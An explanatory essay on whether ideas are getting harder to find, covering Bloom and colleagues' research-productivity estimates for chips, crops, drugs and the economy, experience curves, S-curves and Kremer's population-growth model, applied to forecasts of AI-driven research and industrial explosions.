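"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually measures research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the average income of men with a college degree. This gives the number of researchers that the money could hire. Researchers' pay tends to rise faster than prices, so if the paper had corrected only for inflation, a laboratory with the same staff every year would seem to be increasing its effort. Dividing by a wage also gives less weight to less able recruits, provided that companies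 pay them less.

### Chips

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. In a working-paper version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up research spending at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they used patents to estimate how much of that spending went into semiconductors. By 2014 the industry was using 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to achieve the same 35% annual growth. Research productivity had therefore fallen 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

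The estimated increase in research effort depends on which research is counted. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. Weighting each company's research spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors lowers the increase to eightfold, while a broader count raises it to 26-fold. For Intel alone the increase is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

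In slides summarising the published article, Bui (2025) lists a second test that uses the semiconductor industry's productivity instead of transistor counts. By that measure, research productivity still fell by a factor of 5 to 13 from 1975 to 2011.

### Crops

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Matt Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun describes this growth as remarkably consistent, like Moore's law, apart from the effects of weather. Bloom and colleagues measured yield per acre rather than per farmer because they wanted to isolate the effect of research on plants, and tractors and other machines greatly affect how much one farmer can harvest.

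"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures crop research effort in two ways. The narrow measure covers breeding and genetic modification, and the broad measure adds crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. Between 1969 and 2009, the narrow measure rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and sixfold for wheat, while the broad measure rose between 1.7-fold and 7.3-fold. Research productivity fell most for corn, by a factor of 52 on the narrow measure, because yields grew more slowly at the end of the period than at the start despite the increase in seed research.

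Cotton is an exception to "everywhere we look". On the broad measure, its research productivity rose by about two-thirds.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, object that Bloom and colleagues compare growth with research from the same period, although farm research raises productivity for many years afterwards. The knowledge it produces also loses value, for instance when pests adapt to a resistant variety. The timing objection seems right but may not change much. If research effort has grown at a steady 8% a year, effort ten or twenty years earlier was growing at 8% too, so research productivity falls equally fast whichever we use. The loss of old knowledge could matter more. If breeders spend a growing share of their time keeping yields from falling, measured research productivity drops even if new ideas are as easy to find as ever. However, an OECD essay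 reports that broader measures of American farm technology also show a slowdown, which a changing climate or worse pests can't easily explain.

### Medicines

Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year showed little trend. Approvals per unit of research effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered to about a fifth of their 1970 level by 2014. Bloom and colleagues used the number of approvals rather than a percentage, which they considered the cautious choice.

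Counting approvals gives a cure and a minor addition equal weight, and only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes. So the economists also estimated years of life saved, by multiplying three numbers: the share of deaths a disease causes, the average years of life a victim loses, and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. For example, if a disease causes 20% of deaths, each victim loses ten years, and better treatment cuts the death rate by 5%, the average person gains 0.1 years of life. Spending figures for individual diseases are hard to find, so they measured research effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials.

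In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. For breast cancer, it fell from around 16 years to less than one. From 1975 to 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell almost fivefold when measured per clinical trial, but only 1.2-fold when measured per publication. Neither count measures effort very well, since researchers can divide the same work into more papers.

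Research productivity for both kinds of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then began a long decline. Bloom and colleagues suggest that, at least in some areas, ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later. Progress in metallurgy similarly sped up after a threshold and then slowed. Bui asks whether this rise and fall is normal for new technologies, and whether a study of established ones would miss young fields such as AI and gene editing.

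### Companies and the whole economy

To check whether their cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues looked at publicly traded companies, treating growth in sales, staff or market value as a sign of new ideas. Among the 469 companies whose sales they could follow over three decades, research effort nearly quadrupled and research productivity fell ninefold. Productivity rose at only about 12% of them. But sales growth is a loose measure of technological progress. A young company often grows fast on a small research budget and slows as it matures, so its research productivity would fall even if ideas stayed just as easy to find.

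For the economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output that isn't due to the amounts of labour and capital used. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 while TFP growth has slowed by a little under half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

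### From research productivity to r

Chips were easier to improve than the economy as a whole, even though their research productivity fell faster. It fell faster because the chip industry used up ideas more quickly. Research effort rose by a similar factor in both, 18-fold for chips and 23-fold for the economy, but transistor counts doubled about 21 times while TFP doubled fewer than two times.

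The exponent β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, accounts for this. It equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the technology's yearly growth. For Moore's law, that is 6.8% ÷ 35%, or about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas, so λ is 1 and r is 1/β.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | r |
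|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed companies, by sales | Three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 |
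| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |

With crop protection included, r rises to between 0.2 and 0.3 for corn, soybeans and wheat. For cotton, β becomes negative, meaning ideas got easier to find. Drugs and mortality have no β because Bloom and colleagues did not measure their progress in percentages.

The estimate of β for the economy is fairly stable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that it was 3.4 in the 2017 version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" and 3.1 in the published one. The 2025 paper itself uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 to allow for some duplicated work, which gives an r of 0.31. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) tries two other ways of converting spending into researchers, and these give a β of about 2.5 and an r of about 0.4.

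The value of r for chips varies more but is always well above 1. Counting only semiconductor research, which rose eightfold, gives an r of about 7. The broadest count gives 4.6, and even the misleading figures for Intel alone give 2.6. If we measure progress by the chip industry's productivity instead of by transistors, the appendix gives a β of about 0.3, which implies an r of about 3. All these figures end by 2014 and may be too high for recent chips. Bloom and colleagues assumed steady growth of 35% a year, although people were already debating whether Moore's law had slowed.

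In Solomonoff's model, improvements never get harder, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. With an r of 5, each doubling takes 57% as long as the last, and the series finishes in about 4.7 years. Accounting for the 18-fold rise in research effort therefore delays the explosion by only about eight months. With the economy's r of about 0.3, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

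Real chip research can't run away like this, because experiments and factory construction take time, and computers already in use don't speed up when someone designs a better chip. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats chip technology, chip production and software as three separate feedback loops. Because r is high for chips, a shortage of ideas is unlikely to be what stops the chip technology loop.

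### Why the same research produces less

The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Crawford mentions a model by the economist Samuel Kortum in which research is a random search, and a new invention is valuable only if it beats the best one so far. If someone draws random numbers that have no upper limit, the second draw has a one in two chance of setting a record, the tenth one in ten, and the thousandth one in a thousand. Valuable inventions become rarer in the same way, even if researchers don't get worse at their work.

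How quickly progress slows depends on how many good ideas are left. Each doubling in the number of transistors cut a fixed team's percentage gain by about 13%, while each doubling of total factor productivity cut it by nearly 90%. A much richer supply of good ideas in chips could explain the difference, but we need evidence for that besides these numbers. Physics provides some. In 1971 the smallest features on a chip were about 10 micrometres wide, or tens of thousands of atoms, so engineers could shrink them for decades before the size of atoms became a limit. The sunlight that falls on a field limits how much corn it can grow.

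Another cause is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the *burden of knowledge*. As a field advances, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything, and they specialise more narrowly, so they need larger teams. Jones found that inventors get their first patent later in life and work in larger teams than they used to. He also found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their best-known work about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. He and his colleagues found that the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

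These changes are large but probably explain less than half of the decline. Losing six years from a forty-year career reduces a researcher's output by 15%. If a paper now takes 3.5 people instead of 1.9, each person produces a little over half as many papers. Together these would cut research productivity by a factor of about 2.2, or by less if bigger teams write better papers, while research productivity in the American economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. The burden of knowledge should also matter less for AI systems that do research, because developers can copy a trained system along with everything it has learned.

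In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues described *Eroom's law* ("Moore" spelled backwards). The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Bloom and colleagues' figures for 1970 to 2007 imply a halving about every 11 years, but their average halving time rises to 20 years when the later recovery is included.

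Scannell and his colleagues blamed part of the decline on the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would be hard to sell if each had to be better than the Beatles and people could get the Beatles' records for almost nothing. Similarly, a new drug for high blood pressure has to compete with effective older drugs that became very cheap when their patents expired. They also blamed regulators for requiring more evidence than they once did. Since 1962, for example, American companies have had to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Stricter approval can lower research productivity without changing what scientists can discover, so Eroom's law is weaker evidence about the supply of ideas than it first appears.

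Bloom and colleagues also raise the possibility that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's failed projects, which would be duplicated work rather than a shortage of ideas. They add that established companies in general may be doing more research simply to defend their market position.

### What counts as an idea

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage. They admit that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title. In a short post, *Should-Read* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

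Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that a great deal depends on this choice. The number of transistors on a chip was rising over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If an idea is something that adds a fixed number of transistors, 18 times as many researchers were producing over a million times as many ideas, so research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes between cases. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues defined an idea as adding a fixed number of years of life, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. Crop yields have also risen in a straight line, but for crops they used percentages.

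In a reply published with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit. But they argued that if exponentially growing research produces only linear improvement, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

The complaint about consistency seems fair, but percentages are the right choice for AI takeoff. An improvement that lets ten more AI researchers run doubles a workforce of ten but barely changes a workforce of a million, so the relevant measure is how much research it takes to double the workforce.

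Guzey and colleagues also try to show that the 18-fold figure for chips is fragile. They start from the eightfold estimate and halve it because semiconductor research now also covers things like solar cells and sensors. They then divide by four, assuming that the most talented engineers have moved to software, and halve the result again because old companies are slow and bureaucratic. With these adjustments, effective research effort has fallen by half since 1971 and ideas about chips have become easier to find, though Guzey and colleagues don't believe this conclusion themselves. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone really thinks that the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. They had already corrected for talent by dividing by wages, although Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay tracks ability closely enough.

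Each of these corrections raises r. If research effort rose only fourfold, for instance, r for chips would be about 11. If the critics are right that Bloom and colleagues overstate how much harder chips became to improve, then chips are an even better example of a technology with high returns to research.

### New fields and bad statistics

We can't learn whether new technologies keep replacing exhausted ones by studying one technology at a time. As Guzey and colleagues point out, an economist a century ago might have studied vacuum tubes with no way to know that transistors would replace them. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examined the whole economy, which includes new fields.

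That estimate relies on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. TFP also barely counts free services. Sales of the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* used to count towards economic output, but Wikipedia, which has far more readers, adds almost nothing to it.

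Measurement error in TFP could account for the whole fall in research productivity only if true TFP growth had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, in line with research effort. Bui relays a general version of this argument. Research effort in most of the cases doubles every 10 to 15 years, so the true rate of progress would have to double just as often, and no plausible measurement error is that large.

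A much smaller error would change r. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year, so r would reach 1 if technology had also improved by 4.3% a year, rather than the roughly 1.5% measured by TFP. An error of that size over eight decades still seems unlikely but isn't absurd. We can therefore be much more confident that ideas got harder to find in the American economy than that its r is 0.3.

### Harder ideas without stagnation

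Crawford thinks people outside economics have misread the study. He argues that ideas do get harder to find, but that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. If research effort grows by 4.3% a year and β is 3.1, TFP grows by 4.3% ÷ 3.1, or about 1.4% a year, and can continue to do so while effort grows at that rate. Bloom and colleagues compare this need for ever more research to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, TFP growth would eventually drop to about 0.3%.

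The number of human researchers can't grow much faster than the population forever, but AI might remove that limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a scenario in which the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade, starting when AI contributes as much research effort as people do. Even with r at only 0.31, TFP rises about 50-fold in that decade, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that extra AI researchers are as useful as human ones in every field, including those that depend on slow experiments.

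The economy's low r doesn't prevent such a boom because the new researchers come from progress in AI, not from higher productivity in farming or medicine. If research relied on the whole economy's productivity to pay for more researchers, an r of 0.3 would make growth from the loop fade. But when the researchers come from better chips and software, the returns to research in those two fields matter much more.

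## Experience curves and S-curves

Few technologies have records good enough to estimate research effort as Bloom and colleagues did, but production records are much easier to find. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright used such records to find that the cost of an aeroplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this relationship an *experience curve*, and they call the claim that technologies follow such curves *Wright's law*.

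### A fixed percentage per doubling

As an equation, Wright's law is

C = a Q^(−b)

C is the cost of one unit, Q is cumulative production (the total number of units anyone has made so far), and a is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The percentage by which the cost falls, 1 − 2^(−b), is the *learning rate*.

Solar panels are the best-known example. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives an average price of $106.09 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 in 2019, when it had installed 578,553. Capacity doubled 20.9 times and the price halved 8.1 times, so b is 8.1 ÷ 20.9, or about 0.39, and the price fell by about 24% per doubling. This estimate depends somewhat on the data and method, and Our World in Data itself quotes a learning rate of 20%.

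Each doubling of total production lowers the price by the same percentage, but it requires as many new panels as everyone has made before. On the curve through those two points, cutting the price from $106 to $105 took about 7 kilowatts of new panels, roughly enough for one house. Cutting it from 39 to 38 cents took about 37 million kilowatts. Improving solar panels therefore became about 500 million times harder per dollar of price reduction, though no harder per doubling of production.

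The exponent b is the number of times cost halves per doubling of cumulative production, much as r is the number of times performance doubles per doubling of cumulative research. The two can be very different. Solar prices halved every 5.3 years on average, while installed capacity doubled every 2.1 years. If cumulative research on solar panels took longer than 5.3 years to double, r was above 1 even though b was only 0.39.

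### Testing the curves

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For a series of past dates, they fitted several rules to the data available by then and checked the forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law did best, narrowly ahead of a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The choice of rule affected the errors only about a tenth as much as the choice of technology.

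Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error thus grew from a factor of two after a decade to about five after two decades.

The two rules perform so similarly because production of most technologies grows roughly exponentially. If production doubles every 2.1 years and each doubling cuts the price by 24%, the price falls by 12% a year, and the price alone doesn't show whether production or time is responsible. The rules' predictions differ only when growth in production changes. If production began to double every 4.2 years instead, Wright's law would predict a price fall of about 6% a year, while the generalised Moore's law would still predict 12%. Nagy and colleagues had too few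 cases like this to decide between them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found similar performance across 51 products, and showed mathematically that the expected errors are identical when production grows at a constant rate.

Even a perfect fit would not prove that production causes the improvement. Lafond and colleagues mention that causation may run the other way, because lower prices can increase sales. Companies that expect to sell more may also spend more on research. Other researchers have found technologies that improved a great deal with hardly any production. This matters for AI because production would no longer rise in step with time during a sudden boom, and we can tell little from past data about whether costs would then follow production or time.

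*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested the generalised Moore's law more closely. In its model, cost changes each year by a typical percentage plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. Forecast errors grow with the horizon because shocks accumulate and because the forecaster must estimate the trend from limited data. For a forecast T years ahead based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to T + T²/m. With five yearly changes, this sum is 1.2 at one year ahead and 30 at ten years, so the typical error is five times as large.

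Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies but dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity, leaving 53. This was reasonable for their purpose, but their results therefore describe technologies already known to improve. Someone looking at a new technology doesn't know whether it belongs in that group.

Both rules would have overestimated recent solar prices. Farmer and Lafond reported a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and an average fall of about 10% a year since 1980. Continuing that trend gives about 23 cents for the end of 2025, but the solar industry's technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), reports 9 cents, or 6 to 7 cents in 2013 dollars. For Wright's law, extending the 24% curve from 2019 to the 2,844 gigawatts installed by the end of 2025 gives about 20 cents in 2019 dollars, nearly three times the actual price.

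Part of the gap is due to a glut. Factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of panels a year but shipped only 706 in 2025, and ITRPV partly attributes the earlier collapse in prices to overcapacity. Prices rose slightly in 2025 after the Chinese government intervened. The supposedly constant learning rate is also an average over periods when prices fell at quite different rates, and estimates of it have drifted upwards, from 23.5% in pv magazine's *Solar costs set to continue falling according to ITRPV roadmap* (2020) to 26% in the 2026 roadmap and 26.7% in Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026).

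### Why nuclear power became more expensive

Nuclear power and solar panels both came into use in the 1950s. Farmer and Lafond show that the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants rose two- to threefold over the following decades. For much of that time, expert forecasts of the cost were too low by about a factor of three.

Construction costs also rose in France, but less steeply, even though one state-owned utility built most of the reactors to a few standard designs. France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, cost around four times its original budget and took 17 years to build. In South Korea, however, costs fell while the country built a series of similar reactors.

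A shortage of practice can't explain why reactor costs rose, though it could have explained a slow fall. Builders do get little practice, because each reactor is a huge construction project. The world has built roughly 650 power reactors, compared with billions of solar panels. But 650 is still more than nine doublings from the first reactor, and at a learning rate of 20%, nine doublings would have cut the cost by 87%.

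Changes in the product help explain the rise. American utilities ordered much larger reactors before they had learned from running the smaller ones, and they bought many different designs. Regulators added safety requirements, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and builders had to redo work on half-finished plants. Delays were very expensive because utilities had borrowed the money, often at the high interest rates of the time. A reactor finished in 1985 was a different and probably safer product than one finished in 1970. Farmer and Lafond similarly note that a price per kilowatt-hour includes the cost of making electricity cleaner or safer but not the benefit.

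A solar panel, by contrast, is finished when it leaves the factory. A manufacturer can change one step, see the result within days, and copy a successful change across millions of panels.

### Producing more is not the same as research

According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright studied only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, not improvements from new designs. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) cites the Ford Model T as a product whose cost followed Wright's law quite well. Ford cut the price of the touring car from $850 in 1908 to $290 in the mid-1920s by making the same basic car in growing numbers. Then buyers began to prefer more modern cars from its competitors. In 1927 Ford stopped making the Model T and shut its main assembly lines for months while it prepared a replacement.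 It had built fifteen million Model Ts by then, but that experience had taught it much less about what to make next than about how to make the Model T.

For most modern products, an experience curve reflects the combined effects of practice, economies of scale and research, because all three tend to grow together. Solar manufacturers, for instance, have been switching to new cell designs while building bigger factories. We can't use a learning rate measured in such an industry to predict what would happen if production grew tenfold but research didn't, or the reverse.

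### S-curves and electric light

Wright's law has no end point, since cost can keep falling by the same percentage forever. An *S-curve* does have one. Performance rises slowly while engineers get a method to work, then quickly, and then levels off as the method approaches a limit. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

growth rate of P = k (1 − P/L)

P is performance, L is the limit, and k is the initial growth rate. When P is far below L, growth is almost exponential. At half the limit, the growth rate has fallen to k/2, and near the limit it approaches zero. More research effort can't push the same method past L, whereas in the idea production equation a larger effort can always restore the growth rate despite diminishing returns.

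A different method can have a higher limit. Electric lighting has used several methods, which engineers compare by *lumens per watt*, the visible light a lamp gives for the power it uses. The figures below are approximate.

| Method | When new | When mature |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon filament | 2 (about 1880) | 4 |
| Tungsten filament | 8 (about 1907) | 15 |
| Fluorescent tube | 40 (late 1930s) | 100 |
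| White light-emitting diode (LED) | 5 (1996) | 150 to 200 |

A filament gives off light because it is hot, and most of its energy comes out as infrared. A hotter filament gives a larger share of visible light, but carbon evaporates too quickly at high temperatures. Tungsten can run hotter, but it melts at 3,422 °C, and ordinary tungsten bulbs improved little after the First World War. Fluorescent tubes aren't bound by this limit because their light doesn't come from a hot filament. Electricity excites mercury vapour, which gives off ultraviolet light, and a coating turns that into visible light. The conversion wastes about half the energy of each ultraviolet photon. LEDs avoid much of this loss by producing visible light directly in a semiconductor.

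Lighting efficiency rose from 2 to 150 lumens per watt in about 140 years, which is a little over six doublings, or one every 22 years. No single method kept up that pace throughout. The first white LEDs were less efficient than an ordinary tungsten bulb, so someone comparing lamps in 1996 could easily have dismissed the method that would replace all the others.

This sequence may not be typical. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four industries, including lighting. They found that, contrary to the idea of a single S-curve, performance more often stayed flat for long periods and then improved sharply. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or never crossed. Sood, James and colleagues later built this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait and compared it with Moore's law and other rules (*Predicting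 the Path of Technological Innovation*, 2012).

The steps may partly reflect what Sood and Tellis measured, which was the performance of the best product available. That changes only when someone releases a better product, while average cost can fall a little every month. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a few flat years as proof that a technology has reached its limit.

### Seeing the ceiling in advance

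Before growth slows, an S-curve contains almost no information about its limit, L. For example, two technologies could both start at a performance of 1 and initially grow at a rate that would double them every year, one with a limit of 100 and the other with a limit of 10,000. After three years they would stand at 7.5 and 8.0, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. After ten years they would stand at 91 and 929. Modis's forecast of American internet use went wrong in this way, even though he had much more of the curve.

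Physics sometimes gives a better estimate of a technology's limit than the curve. An ordinary silicon solar cell can convert at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and Philipps and Warmuth report a laboratory record of 27.9%, which leaves little room for improvement. They also report up to 35% for laboratory cells that stack a material called perovskite on top of silicon, so each layer absorbs different colours of light. ITRPV expects these tandem panels to enter mass production around 2027. If they succeed, solar efficiency will move to a new S-curve as the old one flattens.

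However, prices can keep falling even when efficiency is near its limit. Solar panels became over a thousand times cheaper between 1976 and 2025, and efficiency accounts for only a small part of that. Manufacturers also used less silicon per watt and built larger, faster factories. The relevant limits for AI are much less clear, because nobody has calculated how good AI software could get, as has been done for the efficiency of silicon panels.

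### Would AI follow a steeper curve?

Experience curves matter more directly once machines build machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) considers an economy in which AI-directed robots do all physical work, including building robots and factories. It estimates that the number of robots could at first double about once a year. If robots become half as expensive to make, they can multiply twice as fast.

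This loop has a much lower threshold for accelerating growth than the software loop. Even if technology doesn't improve, twice as many robots can build robots twice as fast, so growth is exponential at a steady rate. Any learning makes growth accelerate, so b only has to be above zero. For example, if halving the cost takes three doublings of production, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one year, the whole series would take just under five years.

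Davidson and Hadshar think halving the cost of robots would take between one and five doublings. They base this on other industries because they found no trustworthy data for robots. Halving the cost took 1 to 2.5 doublings in computer hardware and 2 to 10 in energy. Some of their other figures, such as 0.2 for Moore's law, come from Bloom and colleagues and are based on doublings of research spending instead of units made. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this difference and assume that robot research would double whenever the number of robots did.

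They also extend the curve over about 30 doublings, because they estimate that the Earth could power a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have ever built. Solar power has had about 23 doublings since 1976. Some limits may also stop the doubling time from shrinking. Philipps and Warmuth report that a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so factories running only on today's panels couldn't double faster than that. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that technology stays frozen and uses records of what 402 American industries buy from one another. He gets a doubling time of about a year without any experience curve, or under two years with construction delays. The first few doublings therefore depend much less on Wright's law than the later ones do.

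In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that a superintelligent workforce should need fewer doublings than humans to halve a cost, because it would learn more from each experiment. One of the authors replied that this would only move it further along the same curve. If an AI learns ten times as much from each robot, then making Q robots teaches it as much as making 10Q robots teaches humans, and the cost becomes

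C = a (10Q)^(−b) = 10^(−b) × a Q^(−b)

With solar's b of 0.39, costs would be 59% lower at every level of production, but each further doubling of production would cut them by the same 24%. The curve would be steeper only if the AI's advantage kept growing. For its b to be twice the human one, its advantage per robot would have to grow about a thousandfold over ten doublings of production.

The reader didn't find that absurd, since modern engineers can design a rope bridge that works the first time, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. He also asked what would happen if ten-year-olds ran a robot company. The author thought they would get stuck early, and suggested that humans might also reach a plateau that a superintelligence would pass. He later accepted that an AI might discover much better ways of learning, as humans did with the scientific method, and that if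 the gains arrived gradually, they could look like a permanently steeper curve.

By the end the two positions were fairly close. The author's algebra is right for a fixed advantage, but the advantage probably wouldn't stay fixed if the AI systems were also improving. Neither side had data on how the slope of an experience curve depends on the ability of the people making the goods.

The answer also depends on why costs fall with production. Better learners should gain a lot if costs fall mainly because makers learn from each unit they produce, but less if the main reason is that large factories are cheaper to run per unit. Nagy and colleagues found that annual production, a measure of scale, predicted costs nearly as well as cumulative production did, which suggests that scale accounts for a good part of the curve.

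## Acceleration in the world economy over the long run

In *The Industrial Explosion*, robots multiply because the economy spends its output on building more of them. Human populations once multiplied in a similar way. Better crops and tools fed more people, and more people had more ideas, including how to improve crops and tools further. This feedback loop may have made growth accelerate for thousands of years, even while ideas got harder to find. It broke down when richer families began to have fewer children, and AI might restart it.

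### More food, more people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the best-known model of this loop from three assumptions.

First, output depends on technology A and population P, while the amount of land stays fixed:

Y = A P^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less food than the last. Land's share of output is 1 − α, which Kremer puts at a third, a generous estimate.

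Second, population grows when income per person is above some fixed level and shrinks when it is below, as Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. If technology doubles, income per person doubles at first, and then population rises until income per person is back where it started. With land's share of output at a third, income per person falls with the cube root of population, so population has to rise eightfold.

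Third, each person is equally likely to invent something, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, so the growth rate of A is gP, where g is a constant. Combining the three assumptions gives

growth rate of P = gP / (1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model of AI researchers. If this continued, population would become infinite at a definite date.

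Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. The world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 3 billion in 1960. Population grew about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and about 2% a year in the 1960s. Over the whole record, annual growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

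In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population over the previous two thousand years. They calculated, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion.

Kremer's third assumption implies that ideas never get harder to find, but growth can accelerate in his model without it. Suppose instead that β is 1 in the idea production equation, so a fixed population's percentage gain halves each time technology doubles. Population rises eightfold with each doubling, so technology still improves four times as fast as before. In general, growth accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is greater than land's share of output. That threshold is a third in Kremer's model. For AI software it was 1, because the number of AI researchers rose only in proportion to A.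 If farmers also use tools and buildings, which people can make more of, land's share, and therefore the threshold, might be only a tenth.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If the regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have progressed faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus's voyages renewed contact.

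| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering but had boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians lacked both and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the four larger regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

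Those odds assume that only size could have produced the order. But the Old World also had more plants and animals suited to farming, and much of Australia is desert. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World's population density, it gave about the right densities for Australia and Tasmania but only a sixth of the actual figure for the Americas. The comparison is fairly good evidence that small, isolated populations invent less, but five regions are too few to show that invention rises in exact proportion to population.

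### Why the loop stopped

Populations can't grow arbitrarily fast. If land's share of income is a third and population grows by at most 3% a year, population growth can offset technological improvement of only 1% a year. Once technology improves faster than that, people get richer.

At first, richer parents had more surviving children, but at higher incomes they began to have fewer. Demographers call this change the *demographic transition*. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that higher wages increase the income parents give up to spend time raising children, especially as women earn more, and that parents may prefer to educate a few children well. World population growth has fallen from about 2% a year in the 1960s to less than 1%.

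More output therefore stopped leading to more people. Economic growth continued but no longer accelerated. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) reports that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

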